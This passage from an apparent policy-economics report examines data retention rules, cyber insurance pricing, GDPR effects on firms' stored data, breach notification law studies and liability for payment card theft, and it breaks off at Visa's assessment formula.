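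The Danish courts have held firms to the retention periods they chose. The hotel chain Arp-Hansen had decided to delete incomplete guest profiles after 180 days and complete ones after 380, so that it could welcome back people who returned about a year later. In the judgment, published by Danmarks Domstole, the judges used the chain's own assessment as the measure of what was necessary, so they did not have to decide how long a hotel needs to keep guest profiles.

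This approach makes the rule enforceable but gives firms a reason to set generous deadlines, because a company that misses its own strict deadline is easier to convict than one that meets a generous one. If Arp-Hansen had written ten years into its policy, the regulator would have had to argue that ten years was too long, which is a harder case. CNIL offers a benchmark for such arguments by recommending that companies keep customers' data for marketing no longer than three years after the relationship ends. The recommendation isn't binding, but a company that ignores it needs a reason. Under that benchmark, the retailer with ten years of records would have to delete most of its dormant ones, even though they still earn more than they cost.

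*Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), a study in law and computer science, accepts part of the critics' case. It attributes the trouble to the difficulty of measuring legal concepts, a lack of concrete guidance, conflicts with other principles such as fairness, the cost of removing data from trained models, and weak enforcement. Clearer guidance would help with the first two causes but not the conflict with fairness, because a company that deletes records of its customers' ethnicity can no longer easily check whether its software discriminates against them.

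For dormant customer records, the fines suggest that weak enforcement is a bigger problem than vague rules. ILVA's case took seven years from inspection to final fine, and no expert had to define "necessary". Njord Law warned after the first ILVA judgment that Denmark might become a "safe haven" where companies would find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. Even the higher fine was only 0.09% of the company's revenue, so it hardly rules that out.

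## Cyber insurance prices and what they depend on

Insurers set cyber premiums in advance, usually once a year, whereas courts and regulators put a price on lost data after the loss. An insurer loses money if its premiums are too low, but premiums fell for three years while attacks increased. The pricing formulas that American insurers have filed with state regulators depend mainly on a firm's size, industry and security. If premiums rose with the number of records instead, a firm would pay for its dormant data every year, whether or not anyone stole them.

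### What a policy pays for

A cyber policy covers the firm's own losses (first-party cover) and claims that other people or regulators bring against it (third-party cover). *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, lists a policy's usual components. Holding fewer records would lower some of these costs much more than others.

| Cover | What the insurer pays for | Effect of holding fewer records |
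|---|---|---|
| Privacy liability | Lawsuits over exposed personal data | Lower cost |
| Payment card liability | Fines and expenses after a theft of card data | None left if the firm stores no card data |
| Incident response | Investigators, letters to victims, credit monitoring, call centers | Fewer letters and calls, same investigation |
| Regulatory defense and fines | Lawyers, and fines where the law allows insurance for them | Somewhat lower cost |
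| Extortion | Negotiators and ransoms | Weakens only the threat to publish |
| Business interruption | Income lost while systems are down | Almost none |
| Data restoration | Rebuilding lost files and software | Slight |

Ransomware is the leading cause of insured losses, and Munich Re, which insures other insurers, found that business interruption was the largest component of cost, at 51%. If that share holds for claims in general, deleting old records would have little effect on about half of what insurers pay.

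The insurer pays only above a deductible, which the industry calls a "retention", and only up to a limit. Common exclusions are war, attacks by foreign states, power grid failures and bodily injury. Many policies also exclude or tightly cap payment fraud, which firms often insure under a separate crime policy.

A policy in the sample described below excludes claims over unfair trade practices unless they arise from the theft, loss or unauthorized disclosure of personal data. This exclusion can affect firms that keep old data, because the Federal Trade Commission treats needless retention as an unfair practice. A firm with this policy might therefore be covered if the agency acted after a theft, as it did against Blackbaud, but not if it acted without one, as it did against InMarket.

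In June 2026, most cyber policies still covered attacks that use AI, according to Currat and colleagues. Munich Re saw no need for broad AI exclusions. Coverage is less clear when a firm's own AI causes the loss, as when a chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, because many policies neither include nor exclude such losses.

### How insurers build a premium

An insurer licensed in an American state must file its policy wording, application form and price formula there. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) studied 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. Of the 69 distinct price formulas it found, 19 used a flat rate, in a few cases adjusted for broad hazard groups. The other 50 multiplied a base rate by factors for things like the coverage limit and the industry, and 39 of those 50 also included a factor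 for the firm's security.

*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a set of slides by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues from the same project, describes how one insurer priced a flat-rate policy for small businesses. The insurer assumed a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It charged $153, which left 35% of the premium for expenses and profit. Under this formula, a shop with 100 customer records pays the same as one with 100,000.

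For larger firms, one filing set the base premium for $1 million of cover by total assets:

| Total assets | Base premium |
|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | $5,000 |
| $100 million to $250 million | $7,000 |
| $250 million to $500 million | $8,500 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | $11,000 |
| $75 billion to $100 billion | $45,000 |

The insurer then multiplied the base by a factor for the limit, such as 4.786 for $10 million of cover. This factor is less than ten because most losses are too small to reach the upper part of that limit. The insurer also applied an industry factor, ranging from 0.85 for builders and accountants to 1.20 for hospitals, schools and data aggregators, whose business is collecting personal records. A data aggregator would therefore pay only 41% more than a builder of the same size.

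In a California policy, the insurer multiplied the base rate by several factors, including ones for data classification, security infrastructure, payment card controls and past claims. The data classification factor presumably reflects how sensitive the firm's data are, but none of the listed factors is a count of records.

Many of these numbers were guesses. One insurer told regulators that it set its deductibles at "what we believe to be an appropriate level" for each size of client. Another said it had analyzed its main competitors' rates and used its own judgment, and a third had received no claims in three years. If insurers had little idea how often their clients would be attacked, they could hardly have known how much one more record adds to the cost.

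### What the retailer would save by halving its records

Suppose the retailer from the worked example has $200 million in assets and wants $10 million of cover. The base premium is $7,000 and the limit factor is 4.786, so it pays about $33,500 before other adjustments. Deleting five million of its ten million records would not change this figure.

The retailer would save far more by writing a security policy and reviewing it every year. According to its filing, a California insurer multiplies a firm's premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if the firm does both, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if it does neither. At the midpoints of those ranges, the retailer would pay $28,500 instead of $38,500, or 26% less.

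Some insurers do count records. hyperexponential, which sells pricing software to insurers, says that the price of privacy liability cover depends on the number of records, while network security cover depends on the number of devices and business interruption cover on revenue. If privacy liability makes up 40% of the retailer's premium and falls by 18% when the records are halved, the saving implied by Romanosky's 2016 cost curve, the whole premium falls by about 7%, or $2,400. That is a twentieth of a cent for each deleted record, compared with the 8 cents a year that each record costs the retailer in expected losses.

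A small discount for deleting half the records can still be fair. At $4 a record, a theft of all ten million costs $40 million, and a theft of five million costs $20 million. Both exceed the $10 million limit, so the insurer pays the same either way. The retailer pays for everything above the limit, so it gets the full $20 million saving from deletion.

The number of records matters much more under the policy in the earlier example, which covers $50 million above a $1 million deductible. Halving the number of records cuts the insurer's payment for a complete theft from $39 million to $19 million. At a 2% yearly chance of theft, a fair premium would fall by $400,000, but the retailer saves none of that if the insurer uses a pricing formula that ignores the number of records.

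Public filings cover only part of the market. Licensed insurers wrote 28% of American cyber premiums in 2025, according to an annual study by the association of state insurance regulators, cited in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). The rest came from "surplus lines" insurers, which can avoid some of the filing rules. The filings are also at least nine years old, and underwriters can adjust prices for individual clients. They may well charge a hospital chain more for ten million patient files than for one million.

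The price of cyber insurance for small firms still depends largely on their size. In a 2026 sample of ten American insurers that Currat and colleagues cite, a business with 20 to 49 employees paid about four times as much for $1 million of cover as one with no employees. But businesses with the same number of employees, such as a landscaping company and a private clinic, can hold very different files.

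### Prices from 2020 to 2026

The insurance broker Marsh publishes a quarterly index of how much its clients' prices change at renewal. Cyber insurance prices in the index rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, after a surge in ransomware claims, and have fallen since 2023.

| Period | Change in cyber prices in Marsh's figures |
|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Sharp rises |
| Third quarter of 2023 | First of 13 quarterly declines worldwide |
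| First quarter of 2026 | US close to flat, UK down 7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | World down 4%, US flat |

*Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) gives the latest figures. Most clients renew once a year, so thirteen quarterly declines don't amount to thirteen price cuts for each client. A firm whose price fell 5% at each of three renewals would now pay about 14% less than at the start.

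Price cuts were largest for some of the biggest customers. Dyson (2026) reported for S&P Global that British firms with revenue of £1 billion to £5 billion paid 19% less in early 2026. Prices were still above their pre-2019 level.

Gallagher's *2026 Cyber Insurance Market Outlook* notes that insurers examined healthcare and certain other industries more closely and raised some of those industries' rates. The sensitivity of patient files may partly explain this, but hospitals also lose a great deal of money when their systems are down.

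### Why prices fell while attacks rose

Competition is the simplest explanation. Insurers had made good profits after the 2021 price rises. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, American cyber insurers paid out between 40% and 50% of their premiums in claims (their loss ratio) from 2022 to 2024. Such profits attract rivals, and Insurance Times reported that two new underwriting agencies and a new syndicate began selling cyber cover in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Reinsurers such as Munich Re were also willing to take on much of the risk.

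This is a typical soft market, in which insurers compete for business by lowering prices and widening cover. After an attack in 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, for example, insurers created cover for small suppliers that lose profits when a large customer has to shut down. The attack did little to raise prices, partly because some affected companies had little or no insurance.

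Claims also looked manageable. The number of American claims rose 20% in 2025, but Hinton reports that the number of policies rose 33%, so claims per policy fell by about a tenth. But most of the new policies were small add-ons to other business insurance. These add-ons rarely produce large claims, and they make up 63% of policies but only 4% of premiums.

The main cyber policies, which bring in most of the money, did worse. Their losses and legal defense costs rose by about eight percentage points to 57% of premiums. At the insurer Chubb, claims from the largest clients fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies, but the average claim doubled to about $4.4 million, so the cost per policy rose by a third. For its small and midsize clients, the average claim fell from $215,000 to $142,000.

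The loss ratio for the whole American market rose from 48.7% to 53%. Lower prices alone could have caused this, because an 8% cut would produce the same increase with no change in claims. So the rise is weak evidence that attacks had become more expensive for insurers by the end of 2025.

### Warnings from the rating agencies

Two credit rating agencies have warned that prices may be too low for the risk. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Moody's expects fully autonomous malware to be three to five years away but already sees "early indications of autonomous attacks". Moody's also notes that attackers can scan networks for weaknesses faster than defenders can fix them.

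S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, published in mid-2026, describes two possible outcomes. In the first, insurers raise prices gradually and stay profitable. In the second, they keep undercutting each other for another year or two, lose money, and then raise prices steeply, as they did in 2021. S&P thought the first outcome more likely because price cuts in the US were already getting smaller.

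A rough calculation suggests that insurers could absorb a small rise in claims without raising prices, but not a large one. They pay 53 cents of each premium dollar in claims. If expenses take another 30 cents (an assumption, since companies differ), insurers keep 17 cents. The attack data suggest that the yearly chance of theft has risen by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.2. If all claims rose by a factor of 1.2, insurers would pay 64 cents in claims and still make money. If claims rose by a factor of 2.2, they would pay $1.17 per premium dollar, before expenses, and would have to raise prices.

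### A modest risk or a slow signal

Falling prices could mean that insurers, who have studied the risk and have money at stake, think it is modest. The decline could also mean that competition and annual contracts keep prices from catching up with a risk that has already grown.

Insurers' statements support the first reading, at least up to the summer. The insurers Dyson interviewed in June thought prices were adequate. Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel said that AI had so far mostly produced better phishing emails and deepfakes, and that the feared wave of automated break-ins had not clearly arrived. The reinsurer Swiss Re concluded that AI was amplifying familiar risks instead of creating new kinds of loss, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026).

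Insurers learn about some losses late because lawsuits over stolen data can take years. Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that third-party claims are rising. Insurance Times quotes a warning that American losses from 2023 and 2024 are still accumulating and could cause price swings in 2027. These slow claims include privacy lawsuits whose cost depends on how many records a firm held, so premiums probably take longer to reflect the cost of keeping old data than the cost of a factory shutdown.

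The regulators' study supports the second view, finding that falling prices did not yet reflect the threats it describes. In *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, Sellers (2026) contrasts the tenfold estimate by Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, with the continuing price cuts. The incident counts show no increase close to tenfold, so insurers had reason not to base their prices on his estimate.

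Much of the dispute depends on timing. Marsh's latest figures end on September 30, 2026, just before the Black October attacks, so they could not reflect the attacks' effect on prices. An insurer that wants to charge more generally has to wait until a policy expires. If renewals were spread evenly over the year, only about a tenth of firms would have renewed between the end of October and early December.

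Prices through September are therefore fair evidence that insured losses had not risen much by then, but almost no evidence about October. Renewals in 2027 will be a better test. If prices stay flat after October's claims come in, insurers probably regard the damage as modest. *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that S&P now thinks American prices may rise in the second half of 2027, while European insurers remain under pressure. A rise that late would fit the second reading, since it would come about a year after the attacks.

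Insurers may change policy terms before they change prices. Hemenway reports that insurers were already scrutinizing cyber risks linked to AI, suppliers, privacy and ransomware more closely in the third quarter, and S&P describes questions about AI cover as unresolved in its forecast. An insurer that fears a wave of AI attacks could lower its limits or exclude some losses without changing the premium. A firm would then bear more of the cost of a data theft, which would give it more reason to delete old records.

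### Whether insurers make their clients safer

Insurers can make cover conditional on better security. After the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021, many demanded software that detects intruders on individual computers, and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Some British insurers give discounts to firms certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security standard. Currat and colleagues cite research that found insurance had improved clients' security.

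This effect is hard to separate from selection. Coalition says in *Cyber insurance pricing shouldn't be a secret* that it removes badly protected firms with a high chance of a claim from its pool, so that other clients don't pay for them. That lowers Coalition's claims even if the rejected firms remain just as exposed. Insurance makes firms safer only if they fix a weakness to get cover or a lower price.

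In his academic work, Daniel Woods found mismatches between how much underwriters value an area of security and how thoroughly their application forms cover it. In *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, Jain, Hrle and Woods examined 50 home and cyber policies for individuals in the United States and Britain. The median cyber policy cost $99 a year, and they found no evidence of discounts for precautions such as antivirus software or multifactor authentication. At that price, checking a customer's precautions might cost more than the insurer would save.

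Competition can also weaken the security requirements insurers set for businesses. A client told to replace its login system before renewal can look for an insurer that doesn't require this. But S&P says insurers have mostly kept their security requirements despite falling prices, and that these requirements have helped keep the market profitable.

Insurers also have no influence over firms that don't buy cover. Only an estimated 10% to 20% of small and midsize businesses have cyber insurance, according to figures in the regulators' study, so many of the obscure firms that cheap AI attacks have begun to threaten have no insurer.

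### Whether any insurer rewards deletion

Insurers have long asked about stored data. Romanosky and colleagues studied 34 application forms and found that the forms emphasized the number of records and the type of data. The most common question on data management was whether the firm had a policy for retaining and destroying data. A firm whose policy set a very long retention period could still answer yes, just as it could still satisfy NIST's framework.

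Insurers come closest to rewarding companies for holding less data in how they treat payment cards. One insurer asked whether applicants kept card security codes anywhere on their networks and whether they replaced card numbers with tokens. The California formula also had a factor for payment card controls. If that factor depended on similar questions, a shop that stopped storing card numbers would have paid less for insurance. Insurers may have asked such precise questions about cards because the payment card industry already had detailed rules they could copy.

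The filed formulas that Romanosky and colleagues reproduce include no comparable discount for deleting dormant customer records. Currat and colleagues list four security measures as conditions for cover or lower prices: multifactor authentication, intruder detection, backups and oversight of suppliers. Some of the filed formulas let underwriters adjust a premium for a firm's circumstances, so an underwriter could still lower the price for a client that had purged its archive.

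Insurers have good reasons to reward multifactor authentication before data deletion. Multifactor authentication makes many kinds of intrusion less likely, including those that end in ransomware or payment fraud, while deletion reduces only the costs that depend on the number of records. Multifactor authentication is also easier to check. An underwriter can ask for a demonstration of the login system, but would have to search backups, mailboxes and suppliers' computers to confirm that a million old records were gone.

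An insurer could avoid most of that checking by writing the retention period into the contract. Suppose the retailer promises to delete customers' records after three years in return for a lower premium, and the contract excludes the costs of notifying or compensating anyone whose stolen record was older than that. If a thief took ten-year-old records, the retailer would pay those costs itself. The insurer would need to check the records' ages only after a theft, when investigators would be examining the stolen records anyway.

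## Natural experiments on whether law makes firms hold less

Courts, regulators and insurers can all make old records more expensive to keep, but this helps only if firms respond by keeping fewer of them. Comparing firms that delete data with firms that don't is a poor test of this, because those that delete may also be more careful in other ways. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an outside event, such as a new law, that affects some firms but not similar ones. The usual method, difference-in-differences, estimates a law's effect by comparing the change in a group it covers with the change in a similar group it does not.

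The best evidence on storage comes from a study of the GDPR. Most other studies measure identity theft, share prices or sales, which are only loosely related to how much data firms keep.

### European firms' storage after the GDPR

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024; analysis revised February 2026) uses records from 2015 to 2021 from one of the world's largest cloud providers. For billing, the provider tracks how many gigabytes each customer stores and how many hours of computing it uses. One of the researchers works at Microsoft, which sells cloud services, but the study does not name the provider.

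The researchers compared European and American firms before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They classified each firm by whether it had used data centers only in Europe or only in the United States, which matched the location of its headquarters in 98% of cases. They left out firms that used data centers in both places, because the GDPR might cover only part of their data. They also required a full year of steady use, starting two years before the law took effect. The storage comparison covered about 32,700 firms, half of them European.

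European industries might have been growing at a different pace anyway, so the researchers allowed each combination of industry and earlier usage level to follow its own trend. They ended the main comparison in March 2020 to keep the pandemic out of the results.

Before the law, storage at European firms and comparable American firms had moved together. In the first year after it, the European firms stored 12.9% less than the American ones. In the second year they stored 25.7% less and used 15.4% less computing. These percentages are differences in logarithms, which overstate large falls. The ordinary percentages for the second year are about 23% for storage and 14% for computing.

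The study can't show whether European firms stored about a quarter less because they deleted old data or because they collected new data more slowly. If an American firm's storage grew from 100 to 200 gigabytes while a similar European firm's grew from 100 to 155, the European firm would end up with about 23% less without deleting anything.

Demirer and colleagues think the declines in storage and computing were not mainly due to companies deleting unused files as they prepared for the GDPR, because that would not have reduced computing so much. Some companies probably did delete unused files, since storage fell more than computing did. If the retailer in the worked example deleted its dormant records, its storage would fall but its computing would barely change.

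### How well the result holds up

A firm that moved its files to another cloud provider, or to computers in its own building, would appear to have cut its storage. The researchers checked for this in several ways:

- Among firms that apparently used no other cloud provider, the fall in storage was almost the same, at 25.8%. The market data behind this check are unreliable, however, and correctly identified only about 65% of the provider's actual customers.
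- Among start-ups, which seldom own their own servers, the fall was larger, at 42.4%.
- European firms were less likely than American ones to leave the provider after the law took effect.
- The prices that firms paid for storage and computing did not diverge between Europe and the United States.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, which depends on which firms the comparison includes. The estimate rises to 37.3% among firms the researchers could follow throughout, and drops to 15.1% in a larger sample of about 66,500 firms that includes those with no recorded industry.

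Website rules explain part of the fall. The GDPR made many sites ask visitors for consent before tracking them, so firms with active websites may have collected less. Storage fell by 42.1% among firms that used the provider's web services and by 17.4% among the rest. The smaller fall suggests that firms also cut back on data unrelated to tracking visitors.

### Gigabytes and personal records

The researchers could not see what the files contained. A gigabyte might hold 100,000 customer records or a few minutes of video, and the GDPR covers the video only if someone in it is identifiable. Deleting all six million of the retailer's dormant and old records, at ten kilobytes each, would reduce the number of people exposed to a theft by 60% but free only 60 gigabytes, which might be less than a week of footage from one security camera.

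Manufacturers cut their stored data the most, by 40.4%, compared with 25.3% for software firms and 18.0% for other service firms. This is surprising if the cuts were mainly to customer records, since many manufacturers sell to other businesses. Demirer and colleagues note that manufacturers store a great deal of data, including data about their employees, and suggest that they may find it easier than other firms to do without it. They also suggest that less sophisticated firms may have complied by storing less of everything. In that case, the fall in gigabytes is a poor measure of how many people's data a thief could steal.

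The study leaves out multinationals, which include many of the companies with the largest customer databases. The researchers expect the law to have affected multinationals less, because the estimated cost increase was about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms in the study and 14% for the largest.

### What storing less cost

To put a price on the law, the researchers treated it as if it had raised the cost of data by a proportion λ. They inferred λ from how firms changed their mix of data and computing. With C as the amount of computing and D as the amount of data, the relationship is

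log(C / D) = σ × log(price of data / price of computing) + σ × log(1 + λ) + other terms.

The other terms cover each firm's technology and the trend in its industry. The elasticity σ measures how readily firms replace data with computing when data become more expensive. The researchers estimated it at between 0.32 and 0.44, using differences in prices between data centers. If σ is 0.4, a 10% rise in the relative price of data makes a firm reduce its data by only about 4% relative to its computing. Once they know σ, the researchers can calculate λ from any remaining shift away from data.

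The average λ was 22.4%, so firms behaved as if the GDPR had raised the cost of their data by that much. Production costs rose far less, because storage made up 23% of spending on storage and computing, which together were a small share of most firms' costs.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Computing and data as a share of all costs | Rise in production costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 11.8% | 0.62% |
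| Other services | 20.3% | 5.0% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 3.1% | 0.08% |

Across the whole euro area, these increases would total €18.1 billion a year. A cost increase of well under 1% seldom gives a firm reason to change what it sells. But the estimate excludes fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, and products that firms never developed because of the law. It also assumes that, without the law, technology in European industries would have followed the American trend. About 15% of firms had a negative λ, which the researchers attribute mostly to statistical noise, though the law may have led some firms to stop wasteful practices.

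The 22.4% cannot replace p × c in the keep-or-delete rule, because it is a proportion of the price of storage. The retailer's ten million records take up 100 gigabytes. If storage costs $0.25 a gigabyte per year, they cost $25 a year to store, and a 22.4% increase adds less than $6. The retailer's expected loss from theft is $800,000 a year. Personal records take up so little space that even a very large increase in the cost of holding them could barely affect the average cost of a gigabyte.

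### The part played by liability

The GDPR introduced or strengthened many duties at once. Firms had to answer people's requests to see or erase their data, document how they used data, assess risky projects, improve security and report breaches. They also faced larger fines and claims for compensation. Demirer and colleagues list liability for breaches as one of several costs that grow with the amount of data, but do not estimate its share. Answering requests alone could be expensive, and in one survey they cite, 64% of companies handled requests entirely by hand.

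The study comes closest to isolating the effect of enforcement by comparing European countries. If fear of punishment was driving the change, firms in countries with stricter regulators should have cut their storage more. Their storage fell by 6.3 percentage points more, but the uncertainty ranges from a slightly smaller fall than in countries with less strict regulators to one about 16 points larger. The measure of strictness was also old, from a 2008 survey of how firms perceived their regulators.

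European storage began to fall behind in 2018, before regulators had acted against the Danish taxi company or Deutsche Wohnen over old data, so firms responded without waiting for such cases. They may have been reacting to the law's maximum fines, the work it required or their lawyers' advice.

Walsh reports in *GDPR reduced firms' data and computation use* that Demirer also warned that the study "has nothing to say about [GDPR's] benefits for consumers". If thieves got less data because firms had stored less, that would be one of those benefits.

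### Laws that make firms announce breaches

American states adopted laws requiring firms to notify people of breaches one by one between 2003 and 2018, which lets researchers compare states that had such a law with states that did not yet have one. The laws give firms a reason to hold less data, since a firm need not write to people whose records it has deleted. Early critics even objected that the laws might lead firms to stop collecting personal information altogether, as Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) recount in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*

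No study of data breach notification laws has measured stored data directly. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and found that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 5.7%. An earlier version of their study, using data through 2007, found a reduction of only 2%, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

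They did not use the number of breaches, because a notification law makes firms reveal breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet, so the count can rise even when security improves. Complaints of identity theft avoid that problem, but they can fall because people who receive a breach notification letter freeze their credit, in which case the firm may be storing as much data as before.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared the effects of individual provisions of these laws. It matched each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it, choosing the weights so that the mix had the same past identity theft rate as the state. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect. A duty to notify the state's regulator cut identity theft reports by 9.6%. A right to sue cut them by only 3.4%, and reports rose in three of the states that adopted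 one. Kesari suggests that lawsuits have little effect because victims struggle to establish standing and prove damages.

Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren’t Working… But They Could*, found that the laws had no detectable effect on the number of breaches or records exposed, even when they let people sue. The data covered the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019. An early fall in identity theft faded in the longer data.

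| Study | Period | Provision | Change in identity theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | 2002–2009 | Any notification law | −5.7% |
| Vaaler | 2005–2010 | Any notification law | −5.0% |
| Vaaler | 2005–2019 | Any notification law | −2.8% (not statistically significant) |
| Vaaler | 2005–2019 | Law with a right to sue | −3.1% (not statistically significant) |
| Kesari | From 2000 | First notification law | −5.6% |
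| Kesari | From 2000 | Right to sue | −3.4% |
| Kesari | From 2000 | Duty to notify regulator | −9.6% |

These results conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. Vaaler's longer-run estimate is consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 2% rise, which includes Kesari's 5.6% fall. The estimates for a right to sue are almost the same. The laws probably had a small effect on identity theft, or none.

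Of these measures, the number of exposed records is the closest to what minimization is meant to reduce, but the estimate is too imprecise to be useful. It ranges from a fall of two-thirds to a fivefold increase, although Vaaler describes the results as precisely estimated nulls. The range is this wide because of a few enormous breaches. The typical state had about 37,000 exposed records in a year, while California had 4.5 billion in 2016.

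Vaaler also found no effect from notification laws in the period after states had passed laws on data security and disposal. That analysis doesn't test whether the disposal laws themselves made firms delete records.

Comparisons between states can also miss effects that cross state borders. A national retailer usually has one customer database, so a strict law in one state may change how the retailer handles every customer's records. Identity theft would then also fall in the comparison states, and the comparison would understate the law's effect.

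### California's privacy act

Research has barely addressed whether California's act made firms hold less data, although the act looks like a better test of liability because it attaches statutory damages to some breaches. Kesari notes that breach lawsuits rose sharply after it took effect in January 2020, but more lawsuits don't necessarily mean that firms held less data. Kesari left California out of the estimate for a right to sue because too little time had passed. The two economic studies of the act that Demirer and colleagues cite are about the value of consumer data and about lending by financial technology companies.

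The act would be hard to use as a test anyway. The pandemic began within weeks of its start and changed how much data almost every company stored. Like the GDPR, the act also put several pressures on firms at once, since it gave Californians rights to see and delete their data and to stop its sale. Because the right to sue covers only unencrypted data, a firm can reduce its liability by encrypting its records without deleting any.

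The act could help separate these effects because its rights to see and delete data cover purchase histories, but its right to sue does not. If liability matters, firms should have cut back more on Social Security numbers, which the right to sue does cover, than on purchase histories. A researcher with access to the contents of companies' databases could check this within a single firm.

### Whether investors and customers punish firms

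Liability would matter less if the stock market already imposed a lasting penalty on firms that lose data. A 2006 study by Acquisti and colleagues, summarized by Romanosky and colleagues, found that share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a firm disclosed a privacy breach, but that the effect was short-lived. An earlier study had found a significant fall only when outsiders gained access to confidential information. A 0.6% fall takes $60 million off the value of a $10 billion company, but shareholders who don't sell during the dip lose almost nothing.

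The evidence on customers is mixed. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied 20 weeks of debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores. Home Depot, the largest American home improvement chain, lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. Every store in the data belonged to the breached company, so none could serve as an ordinary comparison. The researchers instead compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with the 114 that were farther away. Angry customers could easily switch at the 188 stores, so sales there should have fallen further.

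They found no difference. The estimated effect on sales was zero, but the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 16%. The data on visits are more informative because they rule out a fall of more than about 5%. The design also detects only customers who switched to Lowe's. If people everywhere put off a new kitchen, sales would have fallen equally in both groups, and the comparison would have missed it. Home Depot warned investors about lawsuits and repair costs, but not about lost customers.

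Another study, by Janakiraman and colleagues (2018), looked at a retailer that sold through several channels, such as shops and a website, and suffered a breach in only one. Hydari and colleagues report that customers of that channel spent less there and moved to the retailer's other channels, and that the effect wore off. The two results are consistent if customers avoid the part of a business that lost their data but stay with the company. Older research found that breached firms' sales grew more than other firms' over the next year, though their overall performance was worse.

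The prospect of losing many customers after a breach would give a firm a reason to spend more on security, but little reason to delete dormant records, because former customers have already left. In terms of the worked example, lost sales mostly add to the fixed cost F, which deleting individual records does not reduce.

Few studies have followed what breached firms do next, but research on pollution shows what such a study might look like. Konar and Cohen found in 1997 that after American factories had to publish their toxic emissions, the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions most. A comparable study of data theft would record how many old records each firm held before and after its breach. The closest available research is a 2007 finding that firms appeared to invest more in security once disclosure laws existed. Home Depot apparently learned little from other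 firms' losses, since it was breached with malware related to that used against Target the year before.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test of whether breach liability makes firms hold less data would need a change in what firms must pay after a breach, but not in their other duties. It would also need similar firms that the change did not affect, and a yearly count of the identifiable records each firm holds, by age and type. Nobody appears to have run such a test. Kesari isolated the effect of a right to sue, but on identity theft rather than on how much data firms hold. Demirer and colleagues measured how much data firms stored but could not isolate the effect of liability.

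An older comparison between countries is fairly close to a natural experiment on liability. In the early 1990s, American law made banks responsible for disputed card transactions unless they could show that the customer authorized them. British banks could insist that their systems were infallible and leave the customer with the loss. The security researcher Ross Anderson, whom Hydari and colleagues cite, argued that American banks achieved better security while spending less on it. Hydari and colleagues add that this responsibility probably encouraged the card industry to write its own security standard. That standard limits the card data merchants may keep, so liability may have led firms to hold less. But this is a historical argument about two countries that differed in many ways, and it doesn't measure how much data anyone deleted.

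More recent legal changes allow better natural experiments. Firms in Germany and Austria have the same duties under the GDPR, so a researcher could compare how much data they stored before and after Germany's 2024 ruling on loss of control over data. The comparison would understate the ruling's effect if Austrian firms also stored less because they expected their own courts to rule the same way.

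Tennessee's 2024 limit on class actions makes old records cheaper to keep, so it could be used to test whether firms then hold more of them. The best firms to study would be hospitals and credit unions with few customers outside the state. Cyber insurers may already have the data, since they often ask applicants how many records they hold. At each renewal, an insurer could compare the record counts of its clients in Tennessee with those of its clients in neighboring states.

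The effect might be hard to find even if firms follow the keep-or-delete rule exactly. If a law like Tennessee's lowered the retailer's loss per record to $2.50, the expected cost of a record would fall from 8 cents a year to 5. The retailer would still keep its dormant records, worth 25 cents, and delete its old ones, worth 3. Its decision would change only for records worth between 5 and 8 cents. It would keep the record in the earlier example, which loses half its value each year, for five years instead of four.

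## What firms have done with their data, and what makes them keep it

There is no clean test of breach liability, so the next best evidence is what particular firms have done. Payment cards are the clearest case. Merchants' contracts made them pay when thieves stole card numbers, and tokens have since replaced those numbers in a large share of payments. Companies that gave up other kinds of data mostly did so for reasons other than liability, and AI is giving firms new reasons to keep data.

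### Who pays when thieves steal card numbers

When a customer pays by card, the shop sends the details to its bank, the acquirer. The acquirer sends them across a network such as Visa's to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. If thieves steal the card number from the shop, the issuer loses money first, because it has to refund fraudulent charges and replace the card. The issuer has no contract with the shop, so it can't easily get the money back.

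The card networks get around this with a chain of contracts. US appeals judge Duncan describes the chain in *Paymentech v. Landry's* (2023). Every shop must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card networks created together. If a shop breaks the standard and loses card data, the network can charge the shop's acquirer an "assessment" and pass the money to the issuers. The acquirer then recovers the money from the shop if their contract allows it.

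A Texas appeals judge, Sudderth, in *Visa Inc. v. Sally Beauty Holdings, Inc*, sets out how Visa calculates the charge:

assessment = exposed accounts × fixed amount per account + extra counterfeit fraud on those accounts.

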